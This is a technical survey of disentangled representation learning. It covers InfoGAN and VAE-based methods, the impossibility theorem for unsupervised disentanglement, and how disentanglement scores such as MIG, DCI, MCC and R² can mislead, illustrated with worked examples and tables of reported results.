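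Yang and colleagues ran a similar intervention on GDLAM, disturbing one group of the code and measuring how every group responded. The disturbed group's response averaged 0.91, and leakage into the other groups averaged 0.05. The best earlier model scored 0.68 and 0.24, but its code has no groups, so they split it in half for the test. Sumba and colleagues show their factor swaps only as pictures from their best training run. The pictures show that a swap can work, with some trouble turning cylinders into cubes, but readers can't tell from them how often it fails.

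## Training for disentanglement and its limits

Researchers who want a disentangled code but have no factor labels usually add a term to the loss that rewards a property they expect such a code to have, such as independence between its dimensions. They then test the result on a dataset whose factors they know. InfoGAN added such a term to the GAN loss in 2016, and most later methods change the KL term of the VAE loss.

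### InfoGAN

An ordinary GAN's generator can use its input numbers in any way that yields realistic images, so one number need not control anything recognisable. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the input in two. One part, $z$, is plain noise. The other is a short latent code, $c$, whose make-up the researcher chooses. The split alone changes nothing, because a generator that ignores $c$ can still produce realistic images. InfoGAN therefore adds a reward for mutual information between the code and the image:

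$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\; V(D,G)-\lambda L_I(G,Q),\qquad L_I=\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c|x)\big]+H(c)\;\le\; I(c;G(z,c))$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary GAN loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the true distribution of codes behind each image, which is unknown. A network $Q$ approximates this distribution by predicting the code that produced each generated image. Better predictions raise $L_I$, and training adjusts both $Q$ and the generator to increase it. $Q$ shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

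On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one variable with ten categories and two continuous variables. The bound soon reached about 2.30 nats, the entropy of ten equally likely categories, so the category could be fully recovered from the image. Each category mostly produced one digit. Using the categories to classify real digits gave an error rate of 5 per cent, although training had used no labels. One continuous variable controlled the slant of the digit and the other its width. In a GAN without the reward, changing the code had no clear effect.

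The choice of a ten-way variable for ten digits probably helped. The reward requires only that $c$ can be recovered from the image, which is also possible when the generator mixes slant and width in both variables. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih tried a more stable version of InfoGAN on dSprites, with a three-way variable for the shape and four continuous ones for the other factors. This version's disentanglement scores were low. The model learned only size, and it put information about position into the variable meant for shape. A version with five continuous variables did no better.

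Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute InfoGAN's weaker disentanglement to the lack of any limit on the information in its code. In *IB-GAN*, a design that dates from 2021, the generator first passes its input through a noisy layer, and the loss penalises the information that gets through. On dSprites, they report scores competitive with those of VAE methods and higher than InfoGAN's.

### β-VAE and the cost in reconstruction

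The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues multiplies the KL term of the VAE loss by a number β greater than 1:

$$\ell_\beta(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

To explain why this should help, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, averaged the KL term over the training images and split it into three parts:

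$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

The distribution $q(z)$ pools the codes of all the training images, and $q(z_j)$ is the pooled distribution of one dimension. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The middle term, the total correlation, is zero when the dimensions are independent. The final sum measures how far each dimension's pooled distribution lies from the prior.

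Total correlation is the sum of the entropies of the separate dimensions minus the entropy of the whole code. If three dimensions all copy the same coin toss, their separate entropies add up to 3 bits, but the whole code has only 1 bit of entropy, so the total correlation is 2 bits.

A larger β penalises all three parts. Penalising total correlation makes the dimensions more independent, as intended. Penalising mutual information removes details that the decoder needs, so reconstructions get worse and, at high β, blurry. Kim and Mnih conclude that the best β for disentanglement lies above 1 but gives a higher reconstruction error than an ordinary VAE. Above that value, the code no longer holds enough information to recover the factors.

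AnnealedVAE, a variant by Burgess and colleagues, replaces the penalty with $\gamma\,|\mathrm{KL}-C|$, where the target $C$ starts at zero and rises during training. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the hope is for the code to learn to represent one factor at a time, starting with the one that most reduces the reconstruction error.

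### Penalising total correlation alone

FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds the total correlation with a weight $\gamma$. Calculating it directly would take a pass through the whole dataset at every training step, so Kim and Mnih estimate it as follows:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw one code for each.
2. Make a second batch of codes by shuffling each dimension separately. Every dimension keeps its values, but any link between dimensions disappears.
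3. Train a discriminator to output the probability $D(z)$ that a code comes from the unshuffled batch.
4. Take the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over unshuffled codes as the estimate.

If the dimensions are already independent, shuffling makes no difference, so the best possible output is one half and the estimate is 0. An output of 0.9 for every unshuffled code would give an estimate of about 2.2 nats.

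The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has a loss equivalent to FactorVAE's but uses no discriminator. Instead, it makes a biased estimate of each code's density from the encoder's distributions for the other images in the batch, with a correction for the size of the dataset. Because the KL term already contains the total correlation once, a FactorVAE with weight $\gamma$ corresponds to a β-TCVAE with $\beta=1+\gamma$.

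On dSprites, Kim and Mnih's best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 on their own disentanglement score over ten training runs, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE, at nearly the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D, the best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower (3,515 against 3,570). Neither method reliably captured shape in dSprites, perhaps because a continuous dimension is poorly suited to a factor with three distinct values. Chen and colleagues left shape out of their dSprites evaluation and treated it as noise. They found that β-TCVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE at large β and remained a better model of the data. Dropping the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference.

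A low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. If the encoder ignores the image and always outputs the prior, the total correlation is zero and the code is useless. It is also zero if only one dimension carries information, even if that dimension mixes several factors. Kim and Mnih therefore compare methods at equal reconstruction error.

More recent models lose less image quality by using another network to generate the details. Sumba and colleagues train the code in their flow-matching model with a β-VAE or β-TCVAE loss. On Shapes3D, the β-TCVAE version averages 0.96 on the FactorVAE score and 0.83 on DCI, while the β-VAE version averages 0.84 and 0.78. A plain β-TCVAE scores 0.87 and 0.61. The diffusion method EncDiff scores higher than all three, with 1.00 and 0.95.

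The Fréchet Inception Distance measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the method scores 2.12, compared with 2.14 for ordinary flow matching, but one pass through its network takes more than twice as much computation. The disentanglement and image-quality scores come from different models trained on different datasets, so they do not establish that one model achieves both.

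### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone cannot determine a disentangled code. For any prior with two or more independent dimensions, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ turn a code $z$ into a new code $f(z)$ with the same distribution, even though every coordinate of the new code depends on every coordinate of the old one. In symbols, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$, except possibly on a set of codes with probability zero.

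A rotation by 45 degrees is the simplest case. Suppose $z_1$ controls a shape's horizontal position and $z_2$ its size, and the prior is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. Define

$$w_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad w_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The density of the prior depends only on the distance from the origin, $z_1^2+z_2^2$, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged:

$$w_1^2+w_2^2=\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)^2+\tfrac12(z_2-z_1)^2=z_1^2+z_2^2$$

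So $w_1$ and $w_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. Suppose a second decoder rotates its input back by 45 degrees and then applies the original decoder. Given codes drawn from the same prior, it produces the same images with the same probabilities as the original.

The two models differ only in what their coordinates represent. The second uses the sum-and-difference code from the earlier examples, rescaled, so each of its coordinates mixes position and size. A code that is disentangled with respect to one model is therefore entangled with respect to the other. Both models produce the same distribution of images, so images alone cannot identify which model produced them, however many are available. Penalising total correlation does not help either, because total correlation is zero in both models.

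The argument also applies to distributions without the Gaussian's round shape, such as a uniform distribution on a square. Rotation alone would change this distribution by turning the square into a diamond. One can instead stretch each coordinate so that it becomes Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The result fills the original square evenly and mixes both coordinates. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown in 1999 that independent sources cannot in general be recovered from nonlinear mixtures. The theorem adds an explicit way to build a fully entangled alternative.

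### Twelve thousand models

The theorem shows that a mixed code can fit the data equally well, but not that training will find one. To see what happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and evaluated them with six disentanglement scores. All the models had ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture. They differed in the method, the strength of its penalty (six values each) and the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training (50 per setting). The six methods were:

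| Method | What it penalises beyond the ordinary VAE loss |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | The whole KL term, more heavily |
| AnnealedVAE | Distance of the KL term from a rising target |
| FactorVAE | Total correlation, estimated with a discriminator |
| β-TCVAE | Total correlation, estimated from the batch |
| DIP-VAE-I | Covariance between the encoder's means |
| DIP-VAE-II | Covariance between sampled codes |

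The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. Some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular datasets, but none was consistently ahead. FactorVAE's lead over β-VAE on dSprites is therefore weak evidence about which to use on other datasets. However, Locatello and colleagues fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

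They also tested whether good settings carry over. In each trial they picked the setting with the best result for one seed, trained with a different seed, and compared the outcome with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well in this share of trials:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Even in the best case, picking the setting requires factor labels, and the resulting model still does worse than a random model in about a fifth of trials. When both the dataset and the score change, it beats a random model only slightly more than half the time. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term or the estimated total correlation, did not consistently predict the disentanglement scores.

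With stronger penalties, the total correlation of codes drawn from the encoder generally fell, as intended. But the total correlation of the encoder's means generally rose, except for DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly. This matters because researchers normally score and interpret the means. Total correlation can fall in the codes but rise in the means when, for example, a dimension's means vary very little and copy another dimension. The encoder's noise hides the copying in the drawn codes but not in the means.

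Researchers also hoped that disentangled codes would let later tasks use fewer labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained predictors of the factors on 100 examples and on 10,000, and divided the first accuracy by the second. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better ones might give a different result. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) cites later studies that found disentanglement useful for fairness and for abstract visual reasoning. The extended study by Locatello and colleagues, with over 14,000 models and an eighth dataset, again found no reliable gain in sample efficiency.

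### Why some axes win anyway

The theorem covers arbitrary generative models. Locatello and colleagues point out that it does not account for structure in real data, and that a model may have an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits this structure. Rolinek and colleagues showed in 2019 that the VAE's architecture has such a bias. It favours decoders in which different latent dimensions change the image in perpendicular directions, if each image is treated as a point with one coordinate per pixel value.

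The preference comes from the encoder, which adds separate noise to each dimension. Suppose the decoder is linear, with noise of variance 1. A step of 1 in $z_1$ (position) changes the image by 3 units, and a step of 1 in $z_2$ (size) changes it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. For a given image, the remaining uncertainty has variance $1/(1+3^2)=0.1$ for $z_1$ and $1/(1+1^2)=0.5$ for $z_2$. The encoder can match this uncertainty exactly with one $\sigma$ per dimension.

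After a rotation by 45 degrees, the uncertainties about $w_1$ and $w_2$ are correlated. The encoder adds separate noise to each coordinate, so it cannot reproduce that correlation, and its best fit has a variance of 1/6 for each. This raises the loss by $\tfrac12\log 1.8\approx 0.29$ nats per image. Both models still give the data the same probability, as the theorem requires, but the rotated one has a larger gap between that probability and the ELBO. Since training maximises the ELBO, it favours the unrotated axes.

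This bias disappears if both factors change the image equally strongly, because the two orientations then have the same loss. In the linear case, it favours the axes of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. These directions may not correspond to anything a person would name.

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, turn the preference into an explicit penalty. They use a normalising flow, an invertible network whose code is as long as the image, and add

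$$\sum_i \log\|J_i\| - \log|\det J|$$

to the loss. Here $J_i$ is the change in the image per unit step in dimension $i$, and the matrix $J$ has these changes as its columns. The penalty is zero when all the changes are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In the example above it is 0 for the original coordinates and $\log(5/3)\approx0.51$ for the rotated ones.

They trained such flows on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shrunk to 2,352 numbers per image, and counted the latent dimensions that reappeared when they retrained with another seed. After 300 passes through the data, about 121 dimensions reappeared with the penalty and none without it. The VAE methods they tuned for comparison reproduced at most 16 dimensions, but those VAEs had only 32, so the best reproduced about half of its dimensions, compared with 5 per cent for the flow.

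Reproducible dimensions need not match the factors of a dataset. On Shapes3D, the flow has a higher DCI disentanglement than β-TCVAE (0.52 against 0.42) but a lower MIG (0.15 against 0.31). On dSprites, it scores lower on both, with a DCI of 0.07 against 0.25. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the flow scores higher on dSprites but has far fewer reproducible dimensions on CelebA.

### Data that break the tie

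Extra information about the data can rule out the rotated code. Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that a VAE can be identifiable if it also receives an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The latent dimensions must be independent for each value of the variable, and their distributions must change enough from one value to another. The data then determine the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

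The earlier example shows why this works. Suppose the images come in two groups. In the first, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both have variance 1, and in the second, $z_1$ has variance 4 while $z_2$ still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated coordinates, $\tfrac12(\mathrm{Var}\,z_2-\mathrm{Var}\,z_1)$, is 0 in the first group but −1.5 in the second. A learner that requires independence within every group can therefore reject the rotation, which it could not do with the first group alone.

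Locatello and colleagues showed in another 2020 paper that pairs of images can serve the same purpose. Some factors must stay the same within each pair, and one must know how many changed, but not which ones. If two images differ only in the object's size, the disentangled code changes in one coordinate and the rotated code in two, so training the code to change in only one coordinate selects the right axes. Neighbouring video frames are a natural source of such pairs, because little changes between them. With unrelated photographs, the choice of axes still depends on the model's inductive bias.

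### Choosing a model without factor labels

Since the seed matters so much, someone with unlabelled data needs a way to recognise a good run. In 2019, Duan and colleagues proposed using agreement between seeds. Their method trains several models with the same setting, encodes the same images with each, and compares the codes in pairs, allowing for reordered dimensions and flipped signs. A model whose code resembles those of the other runs is a good candidate, because disentangled codes should be similar, whereas a code can be entangled in endless different ways.

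Agreement can also have other causes, since PCA finds nearly the same axes every time, whether or not they are meaningful. In Galperin and Köthe's experiments on CelebA, PCA had about 653 reproducible components but scored 0.52 on a measure that uses labelled face attributes. A flow with a weak penalty had only 25 reproducible dimensions and scored 1.00.

The Latent Space Separation Index, from *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026), instead measures whether different dimensions affect different parts of the output. One version starts by changing each latent dimension in steps, decoding the results and recording how much every output feature varies. A feature is a column in a table of data or a pixel value in an image. This gives a matrix $A$ with a row $A_k$ for each dimension. Lang and colleagues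 average it over several training runs, after matching up the dimensions, and calculate

$$\mathrm{LSSI}=c_1c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\|A_k-A_j\|_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\|A_k\|_1+\|A_j\|_1\big)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. If one dimension has the row (2, 2, 0, 0) and another has (0, 0, 1, 1), the fraction is 6/6, or 1. If the second row is (2, 0, 1, 1), the overlap in the first feature lowers it to 4/8. The factor $c_1$ reduces the index when the strong entries of $A$ cover only some of the features, and $c_2$ reduces it when one or a few dimensions dominate.

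Lang and colleagues compared the index with label-based scores on simulated tables. These are their results for a table with 15 columns and four known factors, where bfVAE is their own method, which combines a target for the KL term with a penalty on total correlation:

| Method | Separation index | FactorVAE score | BetaVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
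| DIP-VAE-I | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| β-VAE | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

They describe the relation as consistently monotonic, but the measures in the table agree only partly. All three put the same two methods on top. Below those, the index ranks DIP-VAE-I third and β-VAE last, whereas the FactorVAE score ranks β-VAE third and the BetaVAE score ranks DIP-VAE-I last. On a larger simulated table, β-VAE is clearly the worst on the index and both label-based scores.

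High index values are harder to reach on images. The position and size of a dSprites shape affect many of the same pixels, so even a perfectly disentangled code would have overlapping rows and a lower score. Lang and colleagues report values no higher than 0.18 on MNIST and 0.12 on CelebA. They call the index a non-causal proxy and recommend it mainly for comparing models and tuning their settings.

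## When disentanglement scores mislead

When two scores rank trained models differently, researchers find it hard to tell which score is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how training arranged the factors in the codes. They can avoid this problem by drawing factor values at random, turning them into codes with a formula they choose, and computing the scores on those codes. The formula determines whether the code is disentangled, so they know in advance what a good score should show.

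### Rotated, duplicated and redundant codes

In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) used ten formulas to compute codes from three factors, each with eleven values from 0 to 1. One formula multiplies the factors by a random rotation matrix. The resulting code is entangled because every dimension mixes the factors, although the reverse rotation recovers them exactly. MIG (0.17) and DCI disentanglement (0.40) are low for this code, but the BetaVAE score is 0.96.

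The BetaVAE score is high because its classifier needs only a recognisable pattern for each factor. Each factor moves the three dimensions by different amounts, so fixing one reduces the differences between codes in a pattern specific to that factor. The classifier learns these three patterns whether or not any dimension belongs to a single factor.

These are the results for five of the codes:

| Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness |
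|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Duplicate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundancy | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With three factors, guessing gives a BetaVAE or FactorVAE score of 0.33, so both scores correctly show that the constant and random codes are useless.

The duplicate code has three parts, one for each of the factors $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first two parts both contain $(a, b, c)$, and the third contains only $c$. Zhang and Sugiyama classify the code as not modular because two of its parts contain all the factors, but it gets three perfect scores. These scores apparently treat the code as seven separate numbers, each of which depends on one factor. The code's DCI completeness of 0.59 supports this reading, since the formula gives about 0.57 for seven numbers. Whether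 the code is modular depends on whether a "dimension" means a part or a single number, so anyone who scores a grouped code needs to state which they mean.

The redundancy code is $(a, -a)$, $b$, $c$, which is modular on either reading. Its FactorVAE score of 0.33 is probably due to the implementation, since Carbonneau and colleagues obtained 1.0 for codes that contained every factor twice. A program would produce 0.33 if it skipped the majority vote and checked whether the dimension that varied least had the same position in the code as the fixed factor had in the list of factors. The extra $-a$ shifts $b$ and $c$ by one place, so only $a$ matches. The same mistake would explain why a code that only reorders the factors scores 0.00.

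Zhang and Sugiyama also report a MIG of 1.00 for both codes. By definition, MIG should be 0 for the duplicate code and 0.67 for the redundancy code, because two copies of a factor leave no gap. Hand-built codes can therefore expose software errors as well as weaknesses in a score.

Zhang and Sugiyama's modularity scores fix one factor, vary the others and measure how much the corresponding part of the code changes. Suppose there are two factors with values 0 and 1, and the first number of the code should depend only on the first factor. If the first factor stays at 0 and that number changes from 1 to 3 when the second factor changes, its variance is 1 instead of 0. The scores add up such errors and convert the total $x$ to $e^{-x}$, so a perfect score is 1. They prove that only a modular code can reach 1.

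Values below 1 are harder to interpret. In the version that uses variance, the rotated code scores 0.80 and the random code 0.78, while a strongly nonlinear mixture of all the factors scores 0.96. The method also requires knowing which part of the code belongs to which factor. However, it is much faster than DCI, taking about 0.01 seconds instead of 897 on a dataset of rendered cars.

### Two requirements that most scores fail

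A score should be high for every code that has the property it measures and low for every code that lacks it. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* checks five scores against these two requirements and finds that only MIG meets both. It checks BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI disentanglement as measures of modularity, and SAP and MIG as measures of completeness.

SAP fails the first requirement when the relation between factors and dimensions is curved. If two factors are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the code contains their fifteenth powers, each dimension determines one factor exactly, but SAP is only 0.32 because a straight line fits the relation badly. DCI disentanglement can also be too low. If there are 11 factors and 11 dimensions, and each dimension has 80 per cent of its importance for one factor and 2 per cent for each of the other ten, the small shares raise the entropy enough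 to reduce the score to 0.6.

A FactorVAE counterexample shows how an entangled code can get a perfect score. Its three dimensions are

$$0.5a+0.4b+0.5c,\qquad 0.4a+0.5b+0.5c,\qquad 0.4a+0.4b+0.6c$$

Every dimension depends heavily on all three factors, yet the FactorVAE score is 1 because the score depends only on which dimension varies least when each factor is fixed. When $a$ is fixed, the first dimension keeps 62 per cent of its variance and the others keep about 76 per cent, so the first varies least. Similarly, the second dimension usually varies least when $b$ is fixed, and the third when $c$ is fixed.

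DCI disentanglement can be high even when the code barely captures one of the factors. Suppose one dimension has an importance of 1 for factor A and 0 for factor B, while another has 0.01 for A and 0.09 for B. The code contains very little information about B, but the score is 0.957 because the first dimension has ten elevenths of the total weight.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested a code for eight factors in which each dimension combines one factor with the next, and they gradually raised the weight of the second factor from 0 to one half. The BetaVAE score stayed perfect throughout, even when every dimension was an equal mixture of two factors. Some other scores fell to 0 at that point, so they cannot distinguish a dimension that mixes two factors from one that mixes all eight. DCI disentanglement can distinguish them, because it reaches 0 only when a dimension is equally important for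 every factor.

The proof that MIG meets both requirements applies to completeness but not modularity, and it assumes that the mutual information is exact. Carbonneau and colleagues found that noise lowers the binned estimate by moving codes into neighbouring bins, even if each dimension still encodes only one factor.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* also cites a 2019 study by Abdi and colleagues, in which the scores disagreed with a qualitative assessment of learned representations. Tests on hand-built codes cannot resolve that disagreement, because they show whether a score detects a known mathematical relation but not whether people would find the code easy to interpret.

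### Correlated, missing and redundant factors

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) used hand-built codes to test the scores common in identifiability research. Papers in this field often prove that a method can recover the factors, then report a high score as evidence that it did. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used MCC, 9 used $R^2$ and 2 used DCI. Here $R^2$ comes from a regression on the whole code, not on one dimension at a time as in SAP.

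They propose that a score should have four properties:

1. It stays the same when the correlation between the factors changes but the encoder does not.
2. It is 1 if the code contains every factor that can vary independently, and below 1 if any of these is missing.
3. It stays the same when a code gains dimensions but identifies the factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for a code that has nothing to do with the data.

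None of the scores has all four. The table also includes T-MEX, a 2025 score based on tests of conditional independence:

| Score | Ignores factor correlation | Detects only real losses | Ignores extra dimensions | Near 0 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | No | No | No | No |
| $R^2$ | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| MIG | No | No | No | Partly |
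| T-MEX | Partly | No | No | Partly |

$R^2$ gives a relatively good result, but it cannot distinguish a rotated code from a disentangled one. A regression can undo the rotation, so both codes have an $R^2$ of 1. $R^2$ measures whether the factors can be recovered from the code, but not what individual coordinates mean.

MCC is supposed to distinguish those two codes, but correlated factors can prevent it from doing so. Take two factors $v_1$ and $v_2$ with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, and a code with the dimensions $v_1+\varepsilon v_2$ and $\varepsilon v_1+v_2$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The derivation by Joshi and colleagues gives

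$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, MCC is 0.89 for uncorrelated factors and 0.99 for factors with a correlation of 0.9, even though the code is equally entangled in both cases. When two factors are nearly identical, their mixture is nearly identical to each of them, so MCC approaches 1. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for entangled codes.

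Correlation between factors raises MCC for some mixtures and lowers it for others. If a code consists of position plus size and position minus size, a correlation of 0.9 between position and size lowers MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference between two similar quantities has little correlation with either. MCC values from datasets with different correlations are therefore not comparable.

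With five or more factors, the MIG of even a perfectly disentangled code falls from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.99. DCI disentanglement is close to 0 even for moderate linear mixing, so it barely separates a code that contains all the factors in mixed form from one that contains no information about them.

To test the second property, Joshi and colleagues removed dimensions from a perfect code for ten independent factors. MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one dimension left, because they averaged only over the matched pairs. $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of missing factors.

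The paper's account of DCI disentanglement is inconsistent. According to a proof in the appendix and the caption of the opening figure, the score stays at 1 as factors disappear, but according to the description of the experiment, it falls steadily. The proof assumes that a predictor for a missing factor assigns no importance to any dimension. But in a finite sample, the predictor can fit chance patterns. Some software also scales each predictor's importances to add up to 1, which makes those patterns count as much as real ones.

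Suppose five of the ten factors are missing from the representation, and the predictors for them spread their importance evenly over the five remaining dimensions. Each dimension then has half its importance for its own factor and a tenth for each missing one, which gives a DCI disentanglement score of 0.35 instead of 1. DCI disentanglement is therefore a poor test for missing factors, and the separate informativeness score is the one to check.

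A missing factor may also be redundant. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so a code that contains only temperature and current loses no information. In their experiments, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement remained near 1 when the missing factor was the cube of a single other factor. When the missing factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, both scores fell as if the code had lost information. None of the scores detected this joint redundancy.

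### Extra dimensions and small samples

Many learned codes have more dimensions than the dataset has labelled factors. For an entangled code in which every dimension is a linear mixture of the factors, Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with 10. This is probably because, among many random mixtures, a few happen to consist mostly of one factor. The predictors can use those and ignore the rest, so the importances look well separated even though the code is still mixed.

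MCC can make the opposite error and score a disentangled code too low. Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over its own group of dimensions, for example by encoding an angle as its sine and cosine, so that the group determines the factor but no single dimension does. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. $R^2$ dropped sharply when the code consisted of nonlinear functions of the factors, some of which combined several factors. However, with two dimensions per factor, 20 factors and 1,600 samples, MCC and DCI disentanglement still separated entangled codes from disentangled ones.

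Small samples create another problem for MCC. With half as many dimensions as samples, and as many dimensions as factors, it averaged 0.83 for pure noise. Two unrelated quantities have a true correlation of 0, but in a sample of size $n$ their measured correlation typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 samples, that is 0.1. MCC then selects the best match for each factor from up to $m$ dimensions, and the largest of $m$ such chance correlations is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ times the typical size (with the natural logarithm). The score for noise is therefore roughly

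$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

This is a rough lower estimate, and it can be far too low for tiny samples. In one case, Joshi and colleagues observed 0.83 but give an estimate of 0.48. They attribute the gap to two causes: the approximation is poor when there are few dimensions, and correlations vary more in small samples.

They conclude that the ratio of dimensions to samples determines the problem and call MCC unreliable when $m/n$ is above roughly 0.1. But their formula does not depend on the ratio alone. It gives 0.48 for 10 dimensions and 20 samples, but only 0.08 for 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 samples, which have the same ratio. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions and 400 samples, it gives about 0.20. So 0.83 is not a typical noise level for large models, and the threshold of 0.1 is only a rule of thumb.

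$R^2$ stays near 0 for noise because it is computed on data not used to fit the regression, where chance correlations from the training sample usually disappear.

### Choosing and reporting scores

Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score on a random code with the same numbers of dimensions, factors and samples as the real one, to show what score noise alone would produce. An MCC of 0.6 is weak evidence of disentanglement if a random code scores 0.5 under the same conditions.

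Scoring pure noise is a useful check even with plenty of data. Carbonneau and colleagues did this with 8 dimensions and 20,000 samples, and DCI disentanglement was still above 0.3 when the predictor was a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. The few weights that stay nonzero by chance look like clear links between dimensions and factors. In Zhang and Sugiyama's test, which used boosted trees, noise scored 0.00. The choice of predictor can therefore matter more than the sample size, and a DCI score is hard to interpret without knowing which predictor was used.

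Using several scores together can expose problems that a single score misses. High informativeness with low DCI disentanglement suggests the factors are present but mixed across the coordinates, as in the rotated code. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting modularity, completeness and informativeness separately, with a result for each factor. An average of 0.8 over five factors could mean that all five score 0.8, or that the code captures four perfectly and misses the fifth entirely.

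They also advise repeating the calculation and reporting the standard deviation. Even with 10,000 samples, DCI with a random forest and the FactorVAE score typically differed by about 0.03 from their values on the full sample of 100,000. A lead of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that one model is more disentangled than another.

Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement reliable when the factors are independent and the code has one dimension per factor. For correlated factors they prefer $R^2$, but someone who wants to interpret individual coordinates still needs a second score, because $R^2$ cannot detect a rotation of the code. When a code has more dimensions than factors, they recommend using several scores and comparing the code with ones that have one dimension per factor.

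Scores can also mislead when only some of the factors are labelled. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect code for eight factors and computed the scores repeatedly, with fewer factors labelled each time. Modularity gives full weight to dimensions that encode unlabelled factors, so its score fell even though the code had not changed. MIG and DCI were unaffected.

Hand-built codes can prove that a score can fail, but they do not show how often trained encoders produce such codes. Joshi and colleagues also left out encoders with random noise, such as those of VAEs, and categorical factors, such as shape in dSprites. The rotated code is still realistic, because the impossibility theorem shows that unlabelled data alone cannot rule it out.

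### Large distributed representations

Large neural networks often represent a property by a pattern across many dimensions, and each dimension may contribute to many properties. MIG, SAP and MCC are based on the single best dimension for each property, so they can give such a representation a low score even when every property is easy to recover.

Lighting and speaker identity, like facial expressions, are too complex for a single dimension. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the lighting in a picture involves the position, direction, colour, size and intensity of each light source. A speaker's identity combines pitch, speech rate and other features that even experts cannot fully list. Measuring completeness fairly would require identifying and labelling all of these components.

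Existing scores also depend on the choice of axes. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a good score should allow for rotation, because each factor in a perfectly disentangled representation still has its own direction after the representation is rotated.

Sample size also becomes a practical constraint, because researchers may have thousands of dimensions but only a few hundred labelled examples. Joshi and colleagues expect the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's activations into a much longer list of features.

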